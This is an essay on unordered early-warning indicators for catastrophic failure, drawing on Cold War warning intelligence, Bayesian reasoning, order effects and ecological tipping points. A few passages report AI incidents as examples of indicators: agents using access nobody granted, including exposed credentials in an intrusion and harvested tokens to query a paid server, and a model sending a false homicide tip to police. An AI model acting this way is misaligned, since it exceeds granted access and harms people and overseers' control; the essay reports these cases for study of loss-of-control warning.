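# Unordered early-warning indicators for catastrophic failure of complex systems

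## What a warning indicator is and why one is rarely enough

An early-warning indicator is an event or condition that people identify in advance because its appearance would make a particular failure or attack more likely. Military intelligence services began compiling lists of such indicators in the early Cold War, when they feared a surprise Soviet attack. Safety engineers look for comparable signs in power stations, aircraft and hospitals. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applied the military vocabulary to artificial intelligence. Some lists link their indicators to successive stages before the event. In an unordered set, the indicators may appear in any sequence, the failure can occur without any particular one of them, and no single indicator proves that the failure is coming.

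The systems that warning indicators monitor are complex, which here means that their parts interact in ways no single operator can foresee. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of accidents after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, added a second property, tight coupling, in which a change in one part quickly alters many others, so a small upset can spread faster than operators can understand it. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents whatever their owners do. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject this as too pessimistic because Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, whereas designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. But they agree with him on the point that matters for warning, which is that engineers usually cannot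 predict every route to an accident.

A catastrophic failure gets through a system's defences and does great harm that people cannot readily undo. The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that such a failure requires several small faults to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. In a surprise attack, the system that fails is the country's defence. In AI, the corresponding catastrophe is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, constrain or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

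### Too few cases to learn from

When catastrophic failures are rare, there are seldom enough past cases to learn what signs come before them. Suppose a type of plant fails catastrophically once in every 1,000 years of operation. A hundred such plants running for ten years will produce one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that they will produce none. If the true rate were ten times lower, the chance of no failures would be about 90%. Ten years without a failure therefore give an engineer little basis for choosing between the two rates, and no basis for saying what signs come before a failure.

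Collecting data for longer does not remove the difficulty. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved that no method can estimate the probability of outcomes not yet seen in a sample to within a fixed proportion of its true value for every possible distribution. The statistician has to assume something about how the rare outcomes are distributed. The few recorded disasters also lose relevance quickly. Cook points out that technology, work practices and repairs keep changing the mixture of hidden faults in a system, so an exact repeat of the last accident is very unlikely. A safe industry also produces less and less evidence. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes commercial aviation as a victim of its own success in this respect, and recommends treating single events as detailed stories and studying ordinary processes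 as well as bad outcomes.

This is why we distinguish leading from lagging indicators. Lagging indicators measure harm already done, such as deaths or crashes. Leading indicators measure the conditions that precede harm, such as overdue maintenance. Which label fits depends on the failure in question. A brief outage caused by an AI agent at one company is a lagging indicator of outages, but it may be a leading indicator of something much worse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats contained incidents as possible early warnings that a monitor looking only for catastrophes would miss. Between May and September 2026, developers disclosed cases in which agents had acted beyond the limits their operators had approved. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also saw the largest of these cases as a possible early warning, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in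 Autonomous Agents* (2026).

### Indicators and indications

The classic definition comes from American military intelligence. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators* (1959), Patton defined an indicator as "a major action which the Soviets must take before they are ready for hostilities" and an indication as "evidence that such an action is being or has been taken". He thought the distinction essential and complained that everyone, himself included, tended to overlook it.

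Patton's "must" is strict. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on the American warning staff for decades, loosened it in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), where she describes an indicator as a known or theoretical step that the adversary "should or may take". The looser wording applies to more kinds of failure, because a chemical plant explosion follows no plan and no particular step has to come before it. For general use, then, an indicator is an event or condition, named in advance, that would make a given failure or attack more likely if it were observed. An indication is evidence that the indicator has occurred.

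The movement of large forces towards a border is an indicator of invasion, and reports in the months before February 2022 that Russian units were moving towards Ukraine were indications. In a plant, the indicator might be a safety alarm that operators have switched off while the process is running, and the indication would be the log entry recording the switch-off. Usually no catastrophe follows, since complex systems always run with some flaws and their crews regard each one as minor.

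For an AI system, a natural indicator is an agent's use of access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's technical report on an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials to further the attack. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a much milder case. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server for data that the public normally pays for. Both events fall under the same indicator, though few people would give them equal weight.

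Evidence of an event can emerge long after the event itself. On July 18, 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic had no indication of this until it discovered the tip ten weeks later, on September 28. Watchers can also have an apparent indication of something that never happened.

### Warnings and forecasts

Indications are the raw material for warnings. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) defines a warning as an explicit communication meant to persuade someone with the authority to act, and it must arrive in time for the action. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former American warning officer, who calls late warning "entertainment". A forecast states how probable an event is, often by some date. It isn't addressed to someone with the authority to act, and it can be accurate even if nobody acts on it.

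Warnings are least accurate about timing. Grabo advised analysts to concentrate on whether the adversary is preparing to attack, which they can often judge well, and to avoid predicting when. In October 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plaine des Jarres in Laos and forecast an imminent major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it. They still believed it, but their readers had begun to doubt it because no attack had come. The offensive came in mid-February, so the analysts had been right that it was coming but four months early about when.

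Intelligence officers also separate strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is inferred from an enemy's preparations and may come months ahead, while tactical warning comes from radar or front-line troops once the attacking forces are already moving. Japan had good strategic warning of the Soviet attack in Manchuria in 1945. Its analysts followed the Soviet build-up from December 1944 and correctly judged that the attack could come at any time after August 1, yet the army there had no immediate notice when it came, around midnight on August 8. The line between the two is not always clear, and Proctor would prefer to use the words only as relative terms. He objects that fixed definitions, such as "six months to two years" for strategic warning, let organisations claim work they want and refuse work they do not. That seems fair as a point about bureaucracies, but indicator lists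 are clearly useful for early, inferential warning, when there is time to respond and the evidence is thin.

### What a single sign is worth

We can calculate exactly how weak the evidence from one sign is. Suppose a plant has a base rate of catastrophic failure of 1 in 1,000 per year. The base rate is how often failure happens before we consider any sign. Suppose also that one sign, the disabled alarm, is present in 60% of the years that end in failure and 10% of the years that do not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, which means the sign is six times as probable in a year that ends in failure as in one that does not.

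A likelihood ratio of 6 does not by itself mean that the plant is now in serious danger, though many people would guess that it does. The following counts, over 100,000 plant-years, show why.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 60 | 9,990 | 10,050 |
| Sign absent | 40 | 89,910 | 89,950 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The sign appears in 10,050 years, and 60 of those, or about 0.6%, end in failure. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the same result. The odds after seeing the sign equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which gives 1/999 × 6 = 6/999, or about 0.6%. The sign is informative without being conclusive, because failure is about six times as likely once the sign appears, but the plant will still almost certainly be fine. The sign's absence is informative too, since it lowers the probability of failure from 0.1% to about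 0.04%.

If the managers sounded an alarm every time they saw this sign, they would give 60 correct warnings and 9,990 false alarms, or more than 160 false alarms for each correct warning. They would also miss 40 failures. A single sign would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to raise the probability of failure to 50%. Few signs come close to that, which is why watchers keep lists of them. Davis writes in *A Watchman for All Seasons* that one abnormal gauge reading may not mean a serious threat, but the warning analyst grows uneasy as more gauges read abnormally at once.

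The probability of failure after a warning sign depends heavily on the base rate. In a plant that failed one year in ten, the same sign with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability to 40%. But the base rate is hard to estimate when failures are rare, and counting incidents does not supply it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Only the last is a rate. Where a harm has never been observed, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends treating the empty record only as "absence of evidence".

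False alarms and misses are also harder to identify in real cases than in a table. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times before May 10, 1940. Colonel Hans Oster, a Dutch source in German counterintelligence, told the Dutch of nearly every planned date, and by the end they no longer believed him. Judged by outcome, all his warnings but the last were false alarms, although each reported a real plan. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges the practice of sorting warnings into plain successes and failures, and the Dutch case suggests a reason to question it. The arithmetic still requires the two categories, so anyone using it has to state beforehand which event, within what period, would count as the failure.

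### Two hard cases

Some signs must precede the failure but are also common in normal times. Suppose such a sign is present before every failure and in 90% of the years without one. It meets Patton's definition, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.0 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so seeing it raises the probability of failure from 0.10% to 0.11%. Troop activity north of the Korean border in June 1950 was such a sign. Davis asks how anyone could have recognised it as preparation for war when similar activity had always turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. In engineering, Dulac and colleagues report that NASA had over 3,000 Space Shuttle waivers in force at any time, each permitting flight with a problem not fully resolved, and that there were just over 4,000 critical components in total. Open waivers therefore preceded every safe landing as well as both of the Shuttle's disasters.

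Such a sign is still an indicator, though a weak one, and it is more useful when it is absent. If the failure cannot happen without the sign, its absence rules the failure out. It is easy to take for granted that observers can tell whether the sign is absent or merely unseen, and that they are right that the failure requires it. Davis conceded that a Soviet attack using only missiles would require minimal preparation, so the indicators might be virtually nonexistent.

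The other hard case is the rare sign that almost proves a failure is coming. Diplomats who burn their codes usually expect to abandon their embassies within days, and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts that the US Navy knew Japanese diplomats were doing so before Pearl Harbor. Suppose such a sign appears before 5% of failures and in only 1 in 100,000 of the years without a failure. The likelihood ratio is 5,000, and seeing the sign raises the probability of failure from 0.1% to about 83%. But managers who relied on it alone would miss 95 of every 100 failures, and they would learn little from it about the form the failure would take. Navy analysts in Hawaii, for example, expected any Japanese attack to fall on British Malaya.

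The figure of 5,000 also has the problem that nobody could have measured it. Showing that a sign appears in one normal year out of 100,000 would require records of several hundred thousand normal years. The likelihood ratio for a near-conclusive sign therefore has to be a judgment, and experienced people disagree about it. Copple describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of impending war. Each officer proposed one and the others disputed it, and after more than 90 minutes they were no closer to agreement.

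## Why the signs have no fixed order, and when order matters

If no single indicator is enough, a watcher needs a list of them. A fixed order suits a failure that can happen in only one way, but many failures can happen in several. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, describe different ways an ecosystem can suddenly shift to a worse state. Conditions may deteriorate slowly until the old state gives way, or a shock, such as a dramatic increase in fishing, may push a population past the threshold at once. A chance fluctuation may also do this when nothing else has changed. A list for the collapse of a fishery therefore needs signs of both overfishing and slow deterioration, and either may appear without the other.

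Preparations can also run in parallel. Patton planned separate lists for Soviet preparations in the air force, ground forces, diplomacy, civil defence, military medicine and the weather service. An air force can disperse its bombers without waiting for military doctors to finish stockpiling blood, so evidence of either may come first.

A slow decline may have no stages. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed records from ten beehives in northern Italy. Five were infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Bees keep a summer hive near 35°C, so a falling temperature might show that a colony is weakening, but neither temperature nor colony size reliably changed before the other. In four hives the colony shrank between August and October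 while the temperature held steady, and in three hives the temperature fell between October and November while the colony kept its strength or grew.

Even when events follow a sequence, people may discover them in a different order. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars and a median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A deepfake made in May can therefore come to light before a collision in January.

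### Lists that assign signs to stages

Patton and his colleagues nevertheless sorted their indicators into four ranges. Long-range indicators were efforts to build up the military capabilities that a general war would require. Medium-range indicators might follow a decision to prepare the country or its forces for any eventuality, or a decision to go to war that had not yet become operational orders. Short-range indicators might appear as the Soviets alerted or positioned forces, either for a specific attack or to meet an American attack they expected. Immediate indicators might come just before the Soviet attack or accompany it.

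The ranges were meant to show how far the enemy had committed itself, from actions compatible with continued peace to actions so urgent and costly that they seemed to commit the state to war. Analysts also hoped to sense how imminent an attack was and how the preparations related to each other in time. Patton did not claim that evidence would arrive in the order of the ranges. He acknowledged that others defined the stages quite differently and that analysts often merged the last two in practice.

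He also saw that the scheme would fail in a local confrontation, where the build-up for a limited attack may be as complete as it will ever be even though no political leader has decided to attack. The short-range indicators are then all present but are little help in predicting whether an attack is coming. Missiles made the problem worse by shortening the time between decision and launch and leaving less activity to observe. A phased list is most useful when preparation is long and visible, and by 1959 the Americans could no longer count on preparation being long or visible.

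A newer phased scheme borrows from the way health agencies track epidemics. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* sorts each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the system, without effective controls.
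4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents settle at a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but less often and less severely.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and controls work.

These phases describe how a type of harm develops over time, rather than the stages leading to a single catastrophe. Each phase calls for a different response, from early monitoring to audits and sustained enforcement, so a regulator who misjudges the phase will choose the wrong response. The order is also not strict, because a type of incident can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

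The researchers tried the scheme on self-driving cars using two records: the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports, and the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars there. They assigned a phase to each month from each record separately, and the two agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database contained no incidents in 54% of those months, although the companies reported at least one collision every month. The phases derived from media reports also did not form a progression. No month fell under "rare occurrence", and fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles in 2016 and 2018 pushed the series into "rapid expansion", but it returned to baseline within 6 to 12 months.

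Deepfakes skipped a phase in another way. Using a simplified three-phase scheme, the researchers found that deepfakes were dormant until March 2022 and then stayed at a raised level for 43 months, with no month of outbreak in between. They conclude that experts should determine the phase, using the statistics as one input. That seems right. The self-driving case, with no more than four reported incidents a month, is a poor test of whether the phases exist, but it shows that nobody could have identified them from the media reports.

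Gregory Stanton's account of genocide is probably the best-known scheme of this kind outside military intelligence. *The Eight Stages of Genocide* (Stanton, 1998) lists classification, symbolization, dehumanization, organization, polarization, preparation, extermination and denial. Stanton writes that genocide "is not a linear process", although the word "stages" suggests a strict sequence. He argues that the later stages logically require the earlier ones, which continue to operate throughout. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network (2023) at Utrecht University, Stanton added discrimination and persecution in 2012, and he stresses that the processes operate simultaneously.

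Stanton's stages therefore have a logical order but no timetable. On his account, nobody can prepare to destroy a group without first classifying people into groups, though both activities may then continue together. A monitor who finds evidence of preparation can infer the classification without having seen it, so evidence of classification adds information only if it is found first.

### Why order usually cancels out

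The plant in the earlier example has a base rate of catastrophic failure of 1 in 1,000 per year, and a disabled alarm there has a likelihood ratio of 6. Managers might also watch for overdue maintenance, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 because it is present in 30% of years that end in failure and 10% of years that do not. A clean inspection is reassuring because it occurs in 40% of years that end in failure and 80% of other years, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

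Suppose further that the signs are independent given the hypothesis. This means that, among years that end in failure, knowing about one sign does not change the probability of another, and that the same holds among years that do not. The odds of failure after all three signs are then

1/999 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 9/999,

or a probability of about 0.9%. Since multiplication gives the same product in any order, the final probability cannot depend on which sign the managers saw first. The probabilities along the way can differ a good deal, however.

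| Order of arrival | After one sign | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm off, maintenance overdue, clean inspection | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Clean inspection, alarm off, maintenance overdue | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

A manager who shuts the plant whenever the probability passes 1% would shut it in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same by the end. So the order of the signs can affect what people do even when it doesn't affect what they should finally believe.

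### When a sign changes the meaning of the next

Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong result if one sign changes the ratio of another. Suppose the managers find that the alarm log has been quiet for a month. If the alarm is working, the quiet log is as reassuring as the clean inspection, with a ratio of 0.5, but if the alarm is off, the ratio is 1 because the log will be quiet whatever is happening in the plant.

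An engineer who learns first that the alarm is off will disregard the quiet log and leave the probability of failure at 0.6%. A colleague who reads the log first may halve the odds, then multiply them by 6 on learning that the alarm is off, and finish at 0.3%. The colleague's mistake is to keep the halving even though a quiet log is not reassuring when the alarm is off. Probability theory gives 0.6% in either order, because a disabled alarm and a quiet log occur together in 60% of years that end in failure and 10% of other years, a ratio of 6. To reach that answer, the colleague has to go back and revise the first step. Simple multiplication fails for the same reason whenever signs are dependent, as when two of them share a cause.

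Experienced people do reinterpret evidence in this way. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports simulator research in which Patriot air defence officers could reach different conclusions from the same information when it came in a different order. The earlier information prevailed if the officers could explain the latest item away; otherwise, the latest item prevailed.

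The timing of a sign can also be evidence. All ten Italian hives showed a marked break in their temperature pattern. In the five that survived, the break came between October 9 and 17, as autumn set in. In one of the five infested hives, it came on September 18, which looks more worrying than a break in October. But in the other four infested hives, it came between October 7 and 22, much like in the healthy ones.

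Where timing is informative, the list can include it. "The hive cools before October" is a different indicator from "the hive cools", with its own likelihood ratio, and "the alarm went off before maintenance fell behind" could be an indicator too. But someone has to supply these ratios. Ten signs can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, and when a failure has happened only a few times, there is too little data to tell which orders are dangerous. An unordered set of ten independent signs needs only ten likelihood ratios. Ignoring the order discards any information it contains, but this is usually reasonable unless there is a strong reason to think a particular sequence matters.

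### How people handle a sequence of signs

People do not multiply likelihood ratios in their heads, and the order of evidence often sways them when it should not. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed that people treat their current belief as an anchor and adjust it with each new item. According to Qiao and Lagnado's summary in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, the theory predicts that when a task is short and simple, people who give a judgment after every item will overweight the latest evidence (a recency effect), while those who judge only at the end will overweight the earliest (a primacy effect). In complex tasks Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency either way, because people who cannot keep everything in mind rely on what they heard last.

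According to *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), the theory predicts order effects when evidence is mixed, but not when every item points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects with conflicting items, and these persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Practice does not seem to prevent order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned to classify planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, through repeated trials with feedback. The order of those two facts still influenced them.

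Qiao and Lagnado compared judging step by step with judging at the end. They gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Among those who gave a judgment after each piece, the average probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last, and the order also affected their verdicts. Those who read each side's evidence as a set before judging showed no reliable order effect, contrary to what Hogarth and Einhorn predicted for complex tasks. In a second study, people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once, and the order effect disappeared again.

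This gives a watch team some reason to reassess its whole list together instead of adjusting its estimate after each report, but doing so doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. When the defence came last, people who had judged the evidence in sets put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, although their own assessments of the evidence implied 0.63.

Order effects may also be less common than averages suggest. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) gave people four independent signals, each correct 60% or 80% of the time, and asked them to guess which of two states was true. Only a quarter to a third of participants responded to order. Their belief was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when a conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier, and they often ended up favouring the wrong state.

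Almost everyone in the experiment made a different error. They tended to reach more extreme conclusions after building up a belief signal by signal than when Sarnoff gave them the same starting probability and one new signal, by as much as 15 percentage points. If this carries over to warning work, an analyst who has followed a worsening situation for months will react more strongly to the next bad sign than a newcomer who starts from the same estimate. Professional experience may do little to prevent this, since the meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects* found no compelling evidence that order affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of judgment.

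### Statistical signs of a tipping point

In ecology and climate science, "early warning signal" usually means a statistical pattern in a long series of measurements. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that many systems show similar patterns as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the system moves abruptly into a different state. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) lists rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the correlation between each measurement and earlier ones) among these patterns. People usually choose the indicators on a list from knowledge of how a particular failure happens, but the statistical patterns are attractive because they don't require that knowledge.

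The reasoning behind them concerns recovery. As a system nears a tipping point it takes longer to return to normal after a small disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* uses the simplest equation with this property,

dx/dt = p − x²,

where x is the state of the system and p is some condition that slowly worsens. The system rests at x = √p, and after a small push it returns there at a rate k = 2√p. When p falls to zero the resting point vanishes and the system collapses. If random disturbances of constant strength σ keep striking the system, its variance is approximately σ²/2k, and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is approximately e^(−k). Let p fall from 1 to 0.01. The rate of recovery drops from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.82. The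 resting point still exists, but the system now wanders further from it and takes longer to come back.

Researchers tested these signs largely on historical records of systems that had changed suddenly. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that choosing cases this way biases the test. Their title refers to a California case in which prosecutors calculated that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968 because, in a population of millions, a match that rare does not make guilt almost certain. Similarly, collapse may be unlikely even when a sign that often precedes it appears.

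To demonstrate the bias, Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so that no tipping point was approaching and any statistical warning of one would be false. Some populations died out anyway, through a chance run of losses. In many of the 266 that did, variance and autocorrelation rose much more just before the collapse than in otherwise identical populations that survived. A population that crosses the threshold by chance has to do so quickly, in a string of steps in the same direction, which produces statistics that resemble those of slow recovery.

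Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were not correct even though these populations did collapse, because collapse was still unlikely when the warning appeared and the population was under a strong pull back towards its normal size. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the point to any unusually large fluctuation, which can produce the same rise in variance whether or not a collapse follows. A list of indicators drawn only from past disasters has the same bias, which repeated experiments avoid because they include the cases in which nothing happened.

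Later work has found both false alarms and late warnings. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that the usual signs can appear when no tipping point is near. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that the signs can also stay hidden until very late if the observed quantity is not the one losing stability. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students' mathematics practice, had a more favourable result. Nearly 78% of the students who showed early signals later had a major change in their grades, so most apparent false alarms had preceded a real change. The signals did not show whether grades would improve or worsen, which limits their use as warnings of failure.

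In the beehive study, Proverbio and colleagues tested whether the signs could distinguish colonies that would collapse from colonies that would survive. In simulations based on a standard colony model, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal in a year of data. With an unrealistically long series of 10,000 days, the signals became significant only after about 1,600 days (more than four years). In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose, but they also rose in healthy colonies. The researchers scored each sign by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen collapsing colony above a randomly chosen surviving one; a coin toss would score 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 on daily data and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, respectively.

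A simple fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. But when the researchers used it as an alarm, with a threshold they chose from the same daily data, it sounded for all five surviving colonies and missed two of the five that collapsed. Ten hives are too few to settle how accurate any of these signs is. Proverbio and colleagues still think an imperfect alert could be useful if it came a month early and the beekeeper could act on it.

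## Choosing indicators of a hostile act

An attack, unlike the collapse of a beehive, needs a decision and usually some preparation, so a warning staff can work out much of its list by asking what the opponent would have to do beforehand. American and British intelligence officers began gathering signs of Soviet and Chinese plans around the time of the Berlin blockade in 1948. Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, repeats a story that President Truman, concerned about the mass of conflicting reports, asked who was keeping track of them. By the time she wrote, specialists in several agencies reviewed each list, and the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed on some shared lists.

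### From hypotheses to things someone can see

Analysts start a list of indicators by writing down the rival explanations of what the opponent is doing. A hostile state may be planning to attack, preparing to defend itself because it fears an attack, or carrying on as usual, which includes holding exercises. The first rule in the U.S. Army Intelligence Center's *Indicators in OOTW* (1995), a lesson on military operations other than war, is to consider every course of action the opponent might take. If analysts consider only an attack, nearly every troop movement will fit that explanation.

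Patton was less even-handed, and wanted warning officers to assume that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to start a war, that they would try for maximum surprise, and that they might decide to attack before they had the forces Americans would think necessary. He called these working hypotheses that anyone could legitimately challenge. He also worried that pressing them on the whole intelligence service would produce alarmist reports, so he preferred to rely on a small group of specialists. Such assumptions help people think of possible indicators because they draw attention to hidden preparations, but they are a poor basis for deciding what an indication means because they leave out other explanations.

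The staff then asks what the opponent would have to do under each hypothesis. Grabo names three kinds of knowledge that help. The first is logic and history, which show that any attacker must supply its forces, move or alert them, and order them to attack. The second is the opponent's military doctrine, which adds detail and can turn "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen or more separate items. The third is the opponent's conduct in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in fighting, because otherwise analysts cannot be sure which actions were preparations for war. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Americans refined their lists for the Soviet Union and its allies. By then, China's 1950 intervention in Korea had become a less reliable guide because Chinese forces and procedures had changed.

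Patton meant his time ranges to separate acts that commit the opponent to war from precautions, and he asked how to tell the two apart in a crisis. Dispersing bombers protects them whether a country plans to strike first or fears that someone else will, so it does little to distinguish the two. Calling reservists away from the harvest is more disruptive, so a government that is merely nervous has more reason to avoid it. Patton also wanted indicators of the decision itself, meaning actions that would suggest Soviet leaders were considering whether to go to war.

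Finally, the staff turns each act into a question that a particular source can answer. In one of the Army's examples, analysts want to know whether insurgents will attack an air base within three months. The indicator is a large store of explosives and mines in mosques in the nearby city. That gives a collector little guidance, so the analysts ask whether more insurgent mule convoys are moving into certain villages near the base between June and August. The collector receives map coordinates, dates and instructions to look for convoys of 10 to 20 mules on the trail from the border. These details are meant to exclude innocent traffic, such as convoys at harvest time or during nomadic migrations.

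Opponents hide some acts too well for anyone to observe them directly. Patton's lists therefore included lesser "contributory" indicators. If several of these appeared together, they would be evidence of a major action that nobody had seen.

### Patton's four kinds of list

A list detailed enough for a specialist in Soviet air operations is of little use to a diplomat on his way to work. Patton planned four kinds of list. A general list would state the major actions in broad terms, and the functional lists, one for each field of preparation, would be much more detailed.

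Lists by source would restate this material for each type of observer or sensor. One dealt with changes in Soviet broadcasting, and another might deal with radar. The list for American embassy staff in Moscow covered things they might notice in their daily routine. Closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual stations might help confirm a suspicion that civil defence preparations had reached a late stage. Foreigners travelling legally by rail would have a list of actions visible from a train window. The lists were meant to catch changes whose significance the observer might otherwise miss.

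Target lists would name the units and installations to watch. Only certain activities would matter at some of these, while any activity would matter at others. Patton's examples of the second kind were an elite unit of the Soviet long-range bomber force and an air transport unit that the Americans suspected of only ferrying nuclear "pills" to operational commands. If the suspicion was correct, a flight by the transport unit would have a high likelihood ratio, because the unit had few innocent reasons to fly.

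Patton admitted that the plan was ambitious mainly because information was so scarce. He expected the full set to be a massive document and wanted a one-page version of each list. He warned that lists often became obsolete quickly. His colleagues had not produced a satisfactory list for missiles, but hoped that experience with American missiles would help them recognise when the Soviets were readying theirs.

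### What a list is good for

Patton meant the lists to direct a search. When analysts saw an apparent pattern of preparation, or even one isolated major indicator, they told collectors abroad which other indicators to look for. By the early 1970s, according to Grabo, collectors hardly ever received a question tied to an item on the list, and some had never received the list. In a crisis they needed exact instructions about what to look for and where, and relief from routine requests. She thought very specific lists for single cities or areas might serve them better.

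Grabo thought that writing a list of indicators might be more useful than having it. Researchers who knew the practical details of a foreign army had to work out, with warning analysts who knew the theory, how that army would go to war. An analyst who had helped write a list seldom needed to consult it afterwards.

Grabo wrote that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning". Even a major crisis involves only a fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and collectors see only a fraction of those. Suppose a list has 200 items, an attack would involve 50 of them, and collectors detect 15. A supervisor who counts ticks may be reassured by the 185 empty boxes, although 15 may be as many as anyone could expect to see before a war. Grabo still wanted to keep indicators that collectors would probably miss, since someone might detect one by luck.

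She also explains why most American lists stopped assigning indicators to time phases. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20–21, 1968, had moved to the border on May 7–8 and waited there for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, by contrast, the Soviets made all their preparations in a few days.

A list of indicators does not make up for poor analysis. Grabo argues in *Warning Intelligence* that inadequate analysis has often been the main cause of failures, including some that people blame on collection. She believes that the Americans could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor if they had fully used their available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese task force. An indicator on a list would have helped only if someone had taken it seriously enough to order that search.

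### Capabilities and intentions

An old military rule holds that intelligence should estimate an enemy's capabilities, not its intentions. A list of indicators that followed this rule strictly would contain only troops, weapons and supplies. Grabo accepts the rule for commanders in the field. In November 1950, American and allied forces in Korea kept advancing because their leaders assumed that China did not intend to intervene, and they had prepared no defence when the main Chinese offensive came.

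She thinks the rule is inadequate for national governments, because political leaders want to know what an opponent will do. The rule also assumes that capabilities are easier to judge than intentions, and she gives cases in which they were harder. The Chinese force that gathered in Manchuria in 1950 was probably at least twice as large as most estimates at the time. During the Vietnam War, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam intended to send enough supplies through Laos to keep its units in the South fighting, but found it very hard to estimate how much was getting through.

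Grabo herself argues that analysts should infer intentions from capabilities. States don't usually pay for a great build-up of forces unless they expect to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single indication of intent. She asks readers to imagine the German High Command in the spring of 1944 wondering whether the Allied armies across the Channel were a bluff. The further a build-up departs from normal behaviour, the stronger the inference. Routine manoeuvres explain a very large concentration of troops, with reserves and supplies behind it, much less well than they explain a small one.

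The argument is weaker when a build-up may be meant as a threat. Some people objected that nobody could have inferred American intentions in October 1962, because the United States never attacked the Soviet missile bases in Cuba. Grabo replies that the Soviets removed the missiles because an attack was likely. This is a fair answer, but it makes her claim hard to test, because a build-up will count as evidence that the state intended to attack whether it ends in war or in a concession.

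She also complains that analysts who readily infer an attack from a build-up in wartime will look for other explanations in peacetime. She regards this as a psychological hurdle, but some of the reluctance is reasonable because the base rate of attacks is much higher during a war than before one. Her complaint is more justified against analysts who played down the evidence of a build-up, or didn't report it, because they thought an attack unlikely.

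### Testing a candidate

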